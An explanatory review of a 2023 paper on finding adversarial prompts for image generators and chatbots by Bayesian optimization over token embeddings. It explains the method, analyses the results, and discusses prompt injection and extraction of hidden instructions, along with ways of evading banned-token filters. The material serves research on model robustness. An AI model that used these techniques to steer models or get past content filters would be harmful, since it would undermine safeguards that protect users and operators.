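# Black-box adversarial prompting by Bayesian optimization over tokens (Maus et al., 2023)

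## Adversarial prompts as a search problem

An adversarial prompt is text chosen because it pushes a generative AI model towards a particular output, often one that a human reader would not expect from the text. *Adversarial Prompting for Black Box Foundation Models*, released in February 2023 by Natalie Maus, Patrick Chao, Eric Wong and Jacob Gardner of the University of Pennsylvania, describes a way to find such prompts automatically. They presented it that year at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, under the title *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*. Their leading example uses Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image generator from 2022. Given the words "a picture of a mountain", it draws mountains, but with "turbo lhaff✓" added in front, it consistently draws dogs. Nothing in the added string mentions a dog, and none of its pieces produces dogs on its own.

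A prompt is the text a user sends to the model. The model first splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Stable Diffusion v1.5 has a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens and represents each one with an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Embeddings let us measure the distance between two tokens, as we would between two points on a map.

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how the output would change if each input number changed slightly. An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and see the outputs. Outsiders had only black-box access to DALL-E 2 and ChatGPT in early 2023, and Maus and colleagues set out to find adversarial prompts under the same restriction.

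### Why the older attacks do not fit

Research on adversarial examples began with classifiers, models that assign a label to an input. In the standard image attack, an attacker changes the pixels of a correctly labeled photograph so slightly that people see no difference, but the classifier changes its label. Later attacks on text classifiers used typos, synonyms and paraphrases meant to preserve the meaning.

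Both versions depend on a clean original and a label, which a prompt lacks. An attack on a classifier starts from a real input, and "small change" means small relative to that input. Users write prompts from scratch, so there is no correct version to stay close to. A label also determines whether a classifier's answer is right or wrong. A generator returns a picture or a paragraph, so somebody has to decide what would count as having changed it.

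Text adds a further difficulty because tokens are discrete. An attacker can change an image's pixel values by tiny amounts, but cannot adjust a prompt this way, even with access to the model's gradients.

On DebugML, their research group's blog, Maus et al. try to preserve the older view of adversarial examples by treating the ordinary prompt as the clean input and the few added tokens as the perturbation. The analogy works well enough for the example in which a mountain turns into a dog. It fails for prompts made up entirely of the attacker's tokens, which the paper also covers, and the formal definition doesn't rely on it.

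### Prompts that people found by hand

The best-known precedent is *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (Daras and Dimakis, 2022), which used only query access to the model. Daras and Dimakis asked for images with writing in them, such as two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, and then entered the nonsense text from those images as prompts. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds fairly reliably, even inside longer sentences. A second string, which they took to mean bugs or pests, worked in about half of the images. Many other strings produced nothing consistent, and Daras and Dimakis acknowledged that finding a good one took a lot of experimentation.

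Daras and Dimakis guessed that such a string works because its internal representation lies close to that of "bird". Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, offered a more mundane explanation based on tokens. The gibberish shares its opening tokens with *Apodidae* and *Ploceidae*, the Latin names of two bird families. On this account, the model is relying on leftover associations with fragments of real words rather than a secret language. Millière used this principle to make up words such as "uccoisegeljaros", which splices together the German, Italian, French and Spanish for "birds" and made DALL-E 2 draw birds. Some of these hybrids had the same effect in another generator, DALL-E mini, but others did not. For example, a word that produced butterflies in DALL-E 2 produced mushrooms in DALL-E mini.

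Millière also pointed out that the method of Daras and Dimakis has no reliable way to find a string that produces a desired image. It finds strings first and then tests what they do.

Early attacks on language models were written in plain English. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, recorded an example by Riley Goodside, who asked GPT-3 to translate a text into French. The text was an instruction to ignore the request and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. Willison named this attack prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the model should treat as data.

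*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) tested handwritten attacks on 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page. The best attacks made the model print a string of the attacker's choosing 58.6 percent of the time and reveal its hidden instructions 23.6 percent of the time. Replacing the verb "say" with "print" in one attack raised the success rate from about 36 to about 44 percent. If changing one verb can make that much difference, manual trial and error is a poor way to look for the best wording, and a systematic search becomes attractive.

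### The formal problem

Maus and colleagues state the attacker's task as a minimization:

$$\min_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{P}_{\text{allow}}} \; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim M_p}\big[\ell(R)\big]$$

Here $p$ is a prompt, a string of at most $d$ tokens, and $\mathcal{P}_{\text{allow}}$ is the set of prompts allowed in the attack. $M_p$ is the model's probability distribution over responses to $p$. Responses vary because an image generator starts from random noise and gives a different picture each time. $R$ is one response drawn from that distribution. The loss $\ell$ assigns each response a number, which is lower when the response is closer to what the attacker wants. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the responses the model might give.

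Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the attacker estimates it. One sends the same prompt $n$ times, scores each response $R_1, \dots, R_n$, and takes the mean:

$$\min_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{P}_{\text{allow}}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(R_i)$$

The image experiments used prompts of $d = 4$ tokens and scored each prompt on $n = 5$ samples. With a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens, there are about six billion billion possible prompts, and the search could try only 5,000 of them in the easier tasks and 10,000 in the hardest. Five samples also give a noisy estimate, so the same prompt can score differently on a second try. The search has to use few queries and tolerate noise, which is why the paper uses Bayesian optimization over embeddings.

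Everything the attacker wants has to go into $\ell$, and Maus and colleagues use two kinds of loss. The classifier loss borrows a separate model that does produce labels. For images this was ResNet18, a small network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that ResNet18 gives to the target class:

$$\ell(R) = -\log g(R)_{\text{CLS}}$$

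where $g$ is the classifier and CLS the target. A picture that ResNet18 rates as 90 percent likely to be the target has a loss of about 0.1. At 5 percent the loss is 3.0, and at a tenth of a percent it is 6.9.

Because the loss averages logarithms, a single clear miss raises it sharply, which pushes the search towards consistent prompts and away from ones that succeed very well most of the time. Suppose one prompt yields four pictures at 90 percent and a fifth at 0.1 percent. Its mean loss is about 1.47. A prompt whose five pictures are all at 25 percent has a mean loss of 1.39, so the search ranks it higher, though most people would say the first prompt is the better attack.

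The same loss works for text with a text classifier. In the first version of the paper, Maus et al. used a sentiment classifier to look for tokens that, placed before "I am sad", would make a small language model continue the text cheerfully.

The feature loss needs no target class. It adds up some measurable property $\phi$ over the parts $r$ of a response and puts a minus sign in front, so that more of the property means a lower loss:

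$$\ell(R) = -\sum_{r \in R} \phi(r)$$

The property can be as trivial as the number of times the letter "q" appears, which one of the original experiments used. The revised paper switched to perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. An attacker who tries to increase perplexity is trying to get nonsense. In an example on DebugML, a few stray tokens placed before a request to explain list comprehension in Python led to a reply about wanting to be called "Alexa".

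The method depends on both kinds of loss returning a graded number. Maus et al. acknowledge in their limitations that a yes-or-no score might give the search too little information, because nearly every early candidate would fail and none would look more promising than the rest.

### What the attacker may write

With classifiers, the usual limit on an attacker is distance from the clean input. Since a prompt has none, Maus and colleagues restrict the tokens instead. They call each set of rules a threat model, and there are three. Take "dog" as the target in all of them. (ImageNet sorts dogs by breed, so an image's score for "dog" is the highest probability that ResNet18 gives to any of the classes under that heading.)

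With *unrestricted prompts*, the attacker may use any tokens, including "dog". Because the attacker can simply name the animal, a search is useful only if it finds a prompt that works better than the animal's name.

*Restricted prompts* exclude tokens that obviously suggest the target class, such as "puppy", "labrador" and dog emojis when the target is a dog. To find these "high-similarity tokens", Maus et al. tried every token in the vocabulary as a prompt by itself and banned each one that gave the target class a log probability above −3.0 (a probability of roughly 5 percent). Scoring some 50,000 tokens takes about ten times as many prompts as the search that follows, which they gave as their reason for limiting the restricted tasks to 32 target classes.

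*Restricted prepending* keeps the ban and adds a fixed phrase that asks for something else, such as "a picture of a mountain" or "a picture of the ocean". The attacker's tokens go in front of this phrase and have to override it. "turbo lhaff✓" comes from this setting. The experiments exclude the target "dog" with the phrase "a picture of a dog", because that phrase already asks for the target.

Maus et al. describe the ban on their blog as excluding tokens related to the target, but the test in the paper concerns only what a token does alone, so many related words pass. One successful prompt for the class "ballplayer" contains "players", and one for "lipstick" contains "eyebrows". The string "pegasus yorkshire wwii taken", which changes the generated image from an ocean to aircraft, includes two words associated with flight: Pegasus is a winged horse, and many planes fought in World War II.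 Some of the prompts found under these rules are better described as oblique hints than as gibberish. Four individually harmless tokens can still combine to produce a dog or a plane, but a human moderator might see a pattern in some of these prompts.

### How far the setup was black-box

The generator is a black box in the attack loop. In each trial, the attacker sends it a string, collects the responses and scores them with a separate model, without using the generator's weights or gradients.

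The search needs a table of token embeddings to move through. For images, Maus et al. took this table from CLIP ViT-L/14, an OpenAI model that relates text to pictures. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, CLIP ViT-L/14 is also Stable Diffusion's text encoder, the component that converts a prompt into numbers for the image generator. The card lists it as fixed and pretrained, meaning that training Stable Diffusion did not change it. The search therefore, in all likelihood, used embeddings identical to those inside the model under attack, which an outsider attacking a proprietary generator could not count on.

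In Stable Diffusion, the prompt influences the image only through the text encoder, so an attacker who has the encoder can predict much of what a change of wording will do. In *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (2023), five extra characters were enough to make an image stray from its prompt, and the attackers chose them using only the text embedding, without querying the generator. *CAHS-Attack* (2025) also explicitly assumes that the attacker has access to CLIP's text encoder but to no other part of Stable Diffusion.

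Maus and colleagues used far less than this. They used only the embeddings of single tokens, to decide which tokens were neighbours, and judged whole prompts by the images they produced. Their text experiments relied even less on access to the target model, an open chatbot called Vicuna 13B. The embeddings came from a small version of BERT, an older, unrelated Google language model. Vicuna received each proposed prompt as ordinary text and split it into its own tokens. The search still found prompts that raised perplexity.

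A later paper by Maus and others, *Joint Composite Latent Space Bayesian Optimization* (2023), repeated the image attack with embeddings from OPT-125M, a small language model trained only on text. The method therefore does not require CLIP's embedding table. It is harder to say how much CLIP's table helps, because the original paper does not compare the two tables on the same image targets.

Later papers define black-box attacks differently. *DiffZOO* (2024) reserves "strict" black-box for attacks in which the text encoder is hidden too. *Erased but Exploitable* (2026) rules out using the victim's own encoder but lets the attacker use a separately obtained one. The search against Vicuna meets both definitions. The search against Stable Diffusion does not meet the first. It is hard to classify under the second, because the encoder it used was off the shelf but was also the victim's own.

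Maus et al. ran all their systematic experiments on open models, using their own hardware. They explain that doing the same on DALL-E 2 or ChatGPT could cost too much, which is plausible, since a single image target can use up 5,000 prompts at five pictures each. Their evidence for closed models is that the aircraft prompt, found on Stable Diffusion, also made DALL-E 2 draw planes in place of the ocean. On DebugML they conclude that limiting API access is not a sufficient defence. But DALL-E 2 also builds its images from CLIP text embeddings, as Daras and Dimakis note. Because the two generators are similar in this way, the example is weaker evidence about closed models in general than it first appears.

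## Token projection and Bayesian optimization, step by step

A search that tries 5,000 of the roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ possible image prompts covers less than one in a quadrillion. To search effectively, it has to use the score of one prompt to guess the scores of others. Embeddings can help with this, provided that tokens with nearby embeddings tend to have similar effects on the output. The tokens' positions in the vocabulary don't help, because tokens 4,000 and 4,001 may have nothing in common.

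Maus and colleagues therefore moved the search into embedding space. An image prompt has four tokens, each embedded as 768 numbers, so every candidate is a list of 768 × 4 = 3,072 numbers. The text experiments used six tokens of 128 numbers each, for a total of 128 × 6 = 768. They call this space "lower-dimensional", which is true compared with the simplest numerical encoding of a prompt. That encoding uses one number per vocabulary entry for each token, so four tokens would need 197,632 numbers.

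### From vectors to tokens

Almost every point in the embedding space falls between tokens, and the generator accepts only text. Token space projection replaces each candidate vector $e$ with the nearest allowed token:

$$\text{proj}(e) = \underset{t \,\in\, \mathcal{T}_{\text{allow}}}{\arg\min}\; \lVert v(t) - e \rVert_2$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_{\text{allow}}$ is the set of allowed tokens, $v(t)$ is the embedding of token $t$, and the double bars denote straight-line distance. The attack projects each of the four vectors in a candidate separately, and the four resulting tokens form the prompt.

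Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers and the vocabulary had three tokens: "river" at (1, 1), "dog" at (4, 1) and "violin" at (5, 4). The search proposes the point (3.6, 1.8), which is 2.7 from "river", 0.9 from "dog" and 2.6 from "violin". The nearest token is "dog", so that becomes the prompt. If the threat model bans "dog", the same point projects to "violin" instead. The projection therefore enforces the ban, and the rest of the search doesn't have to change.

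The point (4.3, 0.6) also becomes "dog", as does every other point whose nearest token is "dog". All of these points give the same prompt and the same expected loss, so the function that the search tries to minimize consists of flat steps with sudden jumps between them. The slope on each step is zero, so it doesn't show which direction lowers the loss. Projection adds information about which prompts are neighbours, but it doesn't make the problem smaller, because there are as many steps as allowed prompts.

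A small move may not change the prompt, in which case the query only gives another noisy measurement of a prompt the search has already tried.

### One cycle of the search

An image run begins with 100 random vectors. The program projects each vector to a four-token prompt and records the prompt's average loss over five images. This step uses 500 images and produces a table of vectors and their losses.

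The program then fits the surrogate model to this table and uses the model to predict the loss at untried points. An acquisition function uses these predictions to choose the next candidate. The program projects the candidate to tokens, sends the prompt to the generator, scores the five new images, and adds the result to the table. Then the cycle repeats. A run ends when it has used its budget of prompts, or earlier if 1,000 prompts in a row bring no improvement (3,000 for restricted prepending, the hardest task).

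The text runs score five outputs per prompt too, but average only the middle three, so that one freak reply cannot decide the result.

Maus and colleagues justify using a query-efficient method by saying that evaluating one prompt can take up to several minutes. Their appendix says a whole run takes 30 to 60 minutes on one data-centre GPU. These figures are hard to reconcile, since a thousand prompts at two minutes each would take more than a day. The appendix figure fits better with their total of about 1,000 GPU hours. A query-efficient method would still save money for an attacker who pays for each image.

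### The surrogate and the acquisition function

The surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives two numbers for any untried point: a predicted loss and an uncertainty. It rests on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are. Let $\mathbf{y}$ be the losses observed so far, shifted so that their average is zero. For an untried point $x$, the prediction $\mu$ and the squared uncertainty $s^2$ are

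$$\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad s^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

The matrix $K$ holds the similarities among the points already tried, $\mathbf{k}$ holds the similarity of $x$ to each of them, and $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise in the scores. In effect, the prediction is a weighted sum of past losses in which points more similar to $x$ count for more. The uncertainty is smaller near points already tried.

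A common kernel is $e^{-r^2/2\lambda^2}$, where $r$ is the distance between two points and $\lambda$ is the lengthscale, which sets how far an observation's influence reaches. Suppose the model has one noise-free observation, with a loss one standard deviation below average. One lengthscale away, the model predicts a loss 0.61 standard deviations below average, with an uncertainty of 0.80. Three lengthscales away, the prediction is almost back to average and the uncertainty is 1.00.

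A simple acquisition function subtracts the uncertainty from the prediction, and the search tries the point with the lowest score. The nearby point scores −1.41 and the distant one about −1.01, so the search stays close to the good observation. If the observation had been one standard deviation worse than average, the nearby point would score −0.19 and the distant one −0.99, so the search would try the distant point instead.

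There are many such rules, including expected improvement, entropy search and the knowledge gradient, which Frazier (2018) covers in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*. Maus and colleagues do not name the rule they used. According to *Taking the GP Out of the Loop* (2025), TuRBO normally uses Thompson sampling, which draws one random loss function that fits the data and picks the point where that function is lowest.

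According to *Taking the GP Out of the Loop*, the computation needed to fit an ordinary Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of observations, or roughly the square in modern software. Going from 100 observations to 5,000 therefore multiplies the computation for each fit by 125,000, or by about 2,500 in modern software. The attack used an approximate Gaussian process for this reason.

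The method also used a deep kernel, which puts a small neural network in front of the similarity measure. The network has layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, so the Gaussian process compares 64-number summaries instead of the original 3,072-number vectors. The network learns these summaries from the losses, and can place two distant vectors close together if their prompts had similar scores. For the image task, it has about 827,000 weights but only 100 scores to fit them to at the start, so its early predictions are probably unreliable. Maus and colleagues did not report how the search performs with a plain kernel, so the network's contribution is unknown.

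### The trust region

A surrogate fitted to a few hundred points in 3,072 dimensions is highly uncertain nearly everywhere, so an acquisition function that rewards uncertainty can use the whole budget on exploration. In 2019, David Eriksson, Jacob Gardner (also an author of the prompt attack) and three colleagues introduced TuRBO, which addresses this by picking candidates only from a box around the best point so far. The box's side length doubles after a set number of successes in a row and halves after a set number of failures.

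*Comparison of High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization Algorithms on BBOB* (2023) lists settings for a search space scaled so that each coordinate runs from 0 to 1. The region's side length starts at 0.8, doubles after three successes, and cannot exceed 1.6. The region restarts if the side length falls below 0.5⁷, or about 0.008. *Our implementation*, a third-party version built on BoTorch, the library that the attack also used, has the same lengths but requires ten successes before doubling. It sets the failure count by dividing the larger of four and the number of dimensions by the batch size (the number of candidates per round), then rounding up.

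With 20 dimensions and batches of five, that comes to four failed batches. An invented run with three successes per doubling might go like this:

| Batches | Best loss | Side length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 1–3 | falls to 2.6, 2.3, 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 4–7 | no improvement | 0.8 |
| 8–11 | no improvement | 0.4 |
| 12 | falls to 1.7 | 0.4 (failure count back to zero) |
| 13–16 | no improvement | 0.2 |

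Twenty more failed batches would halve the side five times, to 0.00625, and trigger a restart, in which TuRBO throws away the local model and begins a new one.

Each loss is noisy because it comes from only five random images, so a mediocre prompt can get the best score by chance. The box then stays centered on that prompt until another one beats its score.

### Could the region shrink at all?

Maus and colleagues report that they left all trust-region settings at TuRBO's defaults. If those defaults include a failure count that grows with the dimension, the numbers are not what one would expect.

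Failures are counted in batches, but the batch size cancels out. The region halves only after at least as many failed prompts in a row as there are dimensions, which means at least 3,072 for images. The easier tasks stop after 1,000 prompts without progress and the hardest after 3,000, so they all stop before the first halving. The only exception I can construct from the rules involves tiny gains.

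Our implementation counts a gain of less than 0.1 percent as a failure, so a series of such gains could delay the early stop while the failure count rises.

The text runs left more room for the region to shrink. With 768 dimensions, the region halved after 768 failed prompts in a row, so it could halve twice before a run reached the limit of 2,000 prompts without progress. A restart requires seven halvings from the initial size, or 5,376 failed prompts, which is more than the whole budget of 5,000.

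So either the region never shrank in the image experiments, or the code used a lower failure count than the default. The commands that Maus and colleagues published with their code set the same stopping limits as the paper and don't change the failure count. A region that never shrinks still restricts the search, since in 3,072 dimensions a box with sides of 0.8 fills only about 10⁻²⁹⁸ of the unit cube. But it can't narrow the search around a promising area, which is much of the purpose of TuRBO. On the default settings, the surrogate and staying near the best point would explain the good image prompts, not an adaptive region.

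### Square Attack: a search without a memory

For comparison, Maus and colleagues adapted Square Attack, a 2020 method for fooling image classifiers. Their version keeps one current vector. In each round it picks a random tenth of the coordinates (about 307 of the 3,072), draws several sets of new values for them, projects each resulting vector to a prompt, and queries the generator. If the best new prompt scores at least as well as the current prompt, its vector replaces the current one.

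Square Attack doesn't fit a surrogate. Between rounds, it keeps only the current vector, its score, and the spread of the last round's losses, which it uses to set the step size. Even after a hundred failed moves in one direction, it is as likely to try that direction again as it was before. TuRBO keeps those failures in its table and can avoid repeating them. It also found successful image prompts more often than Square Attack.

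The published description of the step size contradicts itself. According to the text, scaling by the spread of the candidates' scores makes large steps less likely near convergence, but the printed formula divides by the spread. With the stated constant of 0.1, a spread of 2 gives a step of 0.05, and a spread of 0.1 gives a step of 1. Candidates tend to score alike near convergence, so the steps would grow when they should shrink. The pseudocode also draws new values around the starting vector, whereas in the text they are drawn around the current one. These may only be errors in the write-up, but if the code follows the printed formula and pseudocode, TuRBO was compared with a weaker baseline than the text suggests.

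### Are trust regions necessary?

Maus et al. (2023) called 3,072 dimensions "well out of reach for traditional Bayesian optimization methods". This was the usual view at the time. Frazier's tutorial, for example, recommends Bayesian optimization mainly for problems with fewer than 20 dimensions.

Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, traced much of the trouble to the lengthscale. Two random points in a unit cube are about 1.8 apart in 20 dimensions and about 22.6 apart in 3,072. With a lengthscale of 1, the kernel above gives the more distant pair a similarity of about 10⁻¹¹¹. All points are then effectively unrelated, and the surrogate learns nothing from its data. Hvarfner and colleagues changed the model's prior to favor longer lengthscales in higher dimensions. With that one change, standard Bayesian optimization clearly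 beat the leading specialized methods on several real-world tasks. *BO-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, describes a lengthscale prior that grows with the square root of the dimension as arguably the simplest solution so far.

Matthias Poloczek, one of TuRBO's inventors, co-wrote a follow-up, *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025). They found that poor starting values for the Gaussian process can make gradients vanish, which plays a major role in the failures of high-dimensional Bayesian optimization. These are the surrogate's gradients, which the program can compute without access to the generator. Fitting the lengthscales by maximum likelihood was enough for state-of-the-art results. They also found that methods which encourage local search suit high dimensions better. That supports the idea behind TuRBO, but a search can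 stay local without an explicit box, for instance by changing only a few coordinates of a good point at a time.

*Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) likewise attributes much of the apparent failure to how people configure the standard method. It questions fitting a separate lengthscale for each input dimension when data are scarce. For an image prompt, that would mean fitting 3,072 lengthscales to an initial 100 scores.

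Recent work still uses trust regions. Tang (2026), in *Rethinking Trust Region Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, showed that TuRBO's local model can become too complex or too simple as the dimension and the size of the box vary. Tang's version adjusts the lengthscale to both, and it outperformed standard TuRBO and other popular methods on synthetic problems and trajectory planning. *Taking the GP Out of the Loop* keeps the trust region but replaces the Gaussian process with estimates from the nearest observations, so computation grows only linearly with the number of observations. *Large-Scale Bayesian Optimisation Using Uncertainty-Calibrated Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Trust Regions* (2026) tries to combine local search with a model that stays consistent across the whole space.

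It now appears that ordinary Bayesian optimization can sometimes work in thousands of dimensions. A trust region is one good way to keep the search local, and a sensible lengthscale can have much the same effect. It is less clear how far this applies to the prompt attack. The attack's deep kernel compares learned summaries of 64 numbers, so the distances that cause trouble in 3,072 dimensions do not enter the kernel directly. Its loss also consists of flat steps, whereas a standard Gaussian process assumes a smooth surface.

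## What counted as success, and how often the search succeeded

Maus et al. ran both TuRBO and Square Attack on the image tasks, limiting each run to 5,000 prompts (10,000 for restricted prepending). For the unrestricted task, they drew 400 random targets from the ImageNet classes whose name is a single token, which excludes names such as "brown bear". They drew another 150 from broader classes such as "wolf", which covers timber wolf, white wolf, red wolf and coyote.

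Maus et al. measured success in two ways. A prompt has MPC success (for "most probable class") if ResNet18 ranks the target first, out of 1,000 classes, for at least three of five pictures. It has OPB success (for "out-performing simple baseline prompts") if its loss is lower than that of the class name alone and that of "a picture of a" followed by the class name. A prompt can meet one criterion without the other. For example, if "goldfinch" already produces perfect pictures of goldfinches, a search can pass MPC and fail OPB. The reverse can happen when the class name produces pictures of something else, because a prompt can then have a lower loss even though ResNet18 still mislabels its pictures.

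Each cell below gives the percentage of targets on which TuRBO succeeded, then the percentage for Square Attack.

| Task | Targets | MPC | OPB | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 400 single | 18.5 / 1.5 | 36.8 / 13.5 | 10.5 / 0.0 |
| Unrestricted | 150 broader | 42.0 / 12.7 | 61.3 / 23.3 | 36.0 / 7.3 |
| Restricted | 12 single | 58.3 / 8.3 | 83.3 / 58.3 | 50.0 / 8.3 |
| Restricted | 20 broader | 60.0 / 0.0 | 75.0 / 70.0 | 55.0 / 10.0 |
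| Restricted prepending | 12 single | 25.0 / 0.0 | – | – |
| Restricted prepending | 20 broader | 37.3 / 0.0 | – | – |

The last two rows have no OPB figures because a class name is no longer a strong baseline when "a picture of the ocean" follows it.

### Reading the table

TuRBO beats Square Attack in every comparison, but its rates are harder to compare across rows because the targets differ. Its MPC rate on single classes rises from 18.5 to 58.3 percent when related tokens are banned, because Maus and colleagues picked the restricted targets, one set of 12 and one of 20, at random from classes that had already reached MPC success without the ban. The starting rate for these classes is therefore 100 percent. With the ban, TuRBO solved 7 of the 12 and 12 of the 20, or about 60 percent. On the prepending task, which used three different phrases (a dog, a mountain and the ocean), the rate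 for the same classes fell to between 25 and 37 percent. Those percentages fit 9 successes in 36 attempts and 22 in 59. Some of the drop from 100 to about 60 percent may be chance, since a class that passed once on five noisy pictures might not pass again even without the ban.

These samples are small. Seven successes out of 12, for example, are compatible with a true rate from 28 to 85 percent. More targets could have been tested without scoring the vocabulary again for each one, because a single token's pictures don't depend on the target and ResNet18 returns probabilities for all 1,000 classes at once. One pass over the vocabulary, at five pictures per token, takes about 247,000 pictures and supplies the list of banned tokens for every class. The computation needed for this scoring is therefore not a convincing reason for stopping at 32 targets.

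The unrestricted row for single classes has the largest sample and the weakest result. Although the attacker could use the class name itself, TuRBO beat both simple prompts for only 147 of 400 classes. For another 32 classes it reached MPC success without beating both, so at least one of the simple prompts did as well or better. For the remaining 221 classes, more than half, it achieved neither kind of success.

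TuRBO could not have copied the baseline "a picture of a dog", because that prompt has five tokens and the search was limited to four. It was also unlikely to start with the class name. It began with 100 random prompts, which contain 400 tokens, and if all tokens are equally likely, the chance that the name is among them is below 1 percent. A person would begin with the name and try to improve on it, and the method allows a search to do the same.

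Single classes are also hard to target because some ImageNet classes are very similar. A prompt that produces excellent images of wolves fails if the target is "timber wolf" and ResNet18 classifies the images as "white wolf". The broader classes remove this problem, and TuRBO's MPC rate on them is more than twice its rate on single classes.

One of Square Attack's printed results on the 20 broader restricted classes must be wrong, because its MPC rate is 0 percent but its rate for passing both MPC and OPB is 10 percent. If the 10 percent is right, the true MPC rate is between 10 and 40 percent. It can't be higher because Square Attack passed OPB on 70 percent of the classes, so at most 30 percent could have passed MPC alone. TuRBO's MPC rate is 60 percent, which is above that range.

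The table also seems to rest on one run per target and method. That would be about 1,350 image runs, which at 30 to 60 minutes each would take 680 to 1,350 GPU hours, in line with the reported total of about 1,000. Single runs don't show how much the result for a given class would change with a different random start.

Noise in the scores probably makes the success rates too high. A prompt that draws the target in 30 percent of its pictures has a 16 percent chance of drawing it in at least three out of five. A search that tries 20 such prompts has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one apparent success. The usual remedy is to score the winning prompt again on fresh pictures, but Maus and colleagues do not describe doing this.

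Square Attack, possibly in a weakened form, was the only baseline in the image experiments. *Joint Composite Latent Space Bayesian Optimization* later added a comparison with random sampling, repeating the task of turning a mountain into a dog with a budget of 1,000 prompts. After 400 prompts, TuRBO's best attempt began with the token "cougars" and produced images of cougars. After 1,000, its best attempt produced dogs. Random sampling never produced dogs, so TuRBO was doing more than trying many prompts, at least on this target.

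The same paper tested the deep kernel's neural network. On held-out prompts from the dog task, a Gaussian process had a prediction error of 5.741 with the network and 5.742 without it. The differences on the other two image tasks were similarly tiny. The models in that test were trained only briefly, but if the result also holds for the 2023 attack, the network contributed very little to it.

### One classifier for the search and the score

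ResNet18 both computed the loss during the search and determined success at the end. A low loss can therefore mean that the generator drew a dog or that it drew something ResNet18 misclassifies as a dog, and the success rates do not distinguish between these cases.

Prompts can produce pictures that fool a classifier. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) searched for such prompts in *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*. They used a genetic algorithm to choose the words in a template sentence describing an animal's number, color, pose, surroundings and weather. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, drew the pictures. ResNet101, a larger version of ResNet18, mislabeled 84.7 percent of them on average across ten animals. It mislabeled 4.1 percent with plain prompts such as "generate an image of dog" and 36.5 percent with random words in the template. Each of these errors is a false positive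 for some other class. But Zhu and colleagues accepted any wrong label, and steering a classifier towards one chosen label out of 1,000 is harder, so the 84.7 percent figure can't be used to estimate the errors in the 2023 results.

In another experiment, the score also used a second model, CLIP, to make sure that the animal was still in the picture. Ten volunteers rated how much of the target animal they could see, on a scale from 1 to 10. Pictures from the full search averaged 8.1, and pictures from a search without CLIP averaged 3.3. Without CLIP, the search had often lowered the classifier's accuracy by producing pictures that barely showed an animal.

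Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) ran into the same difficulty in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*. They looked for ordinary-language prompts and other inputs that make a generator leave out the object it was supposed to draw, and they used several classifiers together to detect the omission. When people checked the results on Stable Diffusion v2.1, only 32.5 percent of the apparent failures were real. In the rest, the object was there and the classifiers had missed it. Adding a classifier trained on outlines, which depends less on texture and style, raised the share of real failures to 77.5 percent.

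Bayesian optimization is also good at finding such blind spots. *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* (Le Coz, Ouertatani et al., 2024) tested a dog detector that was more than 99 percent accurate on ImageNet's test pictures. Stable Diffusion drew 50 pictures of dogs for each of 1,032 combinations of viewpoint, color, place, time and weather. The detector recognized 98 percent of the white dogs seen from the side on a sunny beach, but only 66 percent of the blue dogs seen from behind on a foggy mountain at night. Bayesian optimization found the worst tenth of the combinations before it had tested half of all the combinations, far faster than random selection.

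Most of this evidence concerns objects that a classifier misses. Such misses would make the success rates reported by Maus and colleagues too low, while false positives would make them too high, and it isn't known which effect is larger. Many of the successes are probably real, because the published pictures do look like dogs, planes and lipstick. Maus and colleagues generated these pictures with 200 denoising steps instead of the 25 used in the search, so the prompts also worked on fresh samples under slightly different settings.

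Liu and colleagues independently found that adding one artificial embedding to "A photo of a cat" could make Stable Diffusion draw only a car. Human annotators confirmed success in 87.5 percent of such searches on version 2.1. That attack used gradients and an embedding that matches no real token, but it shows that a small addition can override the rest of a prompt. The success rate that Maus et al. report across hundreds of targets remains uncertain because it depends on ResNet18 alone. A second classifier, or a few people looking at the winning pictures, could have resolved much of this uncertainty with little effort.

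### Tokens that are related only in pairs

The ban tests tokens one at a time, so it can miss a pair that together names the target. In a later paper, *Joint Composite Latent Space Bayesian Optimization*, the search put "lancaster wwii unc ces" in front of "a picture of the ocean" and got images of military aircraft. By itself, "lancaster" produces images of towns and "wwii" produces images of soldiers, so both passed the test. Together they refer to the Avro Lancaster, a British bomber of World War II. Maus and her co-authors on that paper pointed this out and called it a clever way around the constraint.

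The same reading fits "pegasus yorkshire wwii taken". Pegasus is the winged horse, but it is also the name of a Bristol aircraft engine of the 1930s and 1940s, which powered the Wellington bomber and the Sunderland flying boat, among others. Yorkshire had many bomber airfields during the war. Three of the four tokens are therefore associated with wartime aviation, and a caption for an archive photograph of a bomber could easily contain all four. We can only guess whether Stable Diffusion relies on these associations, because nobody has reported testing the tokens in smaller groups.

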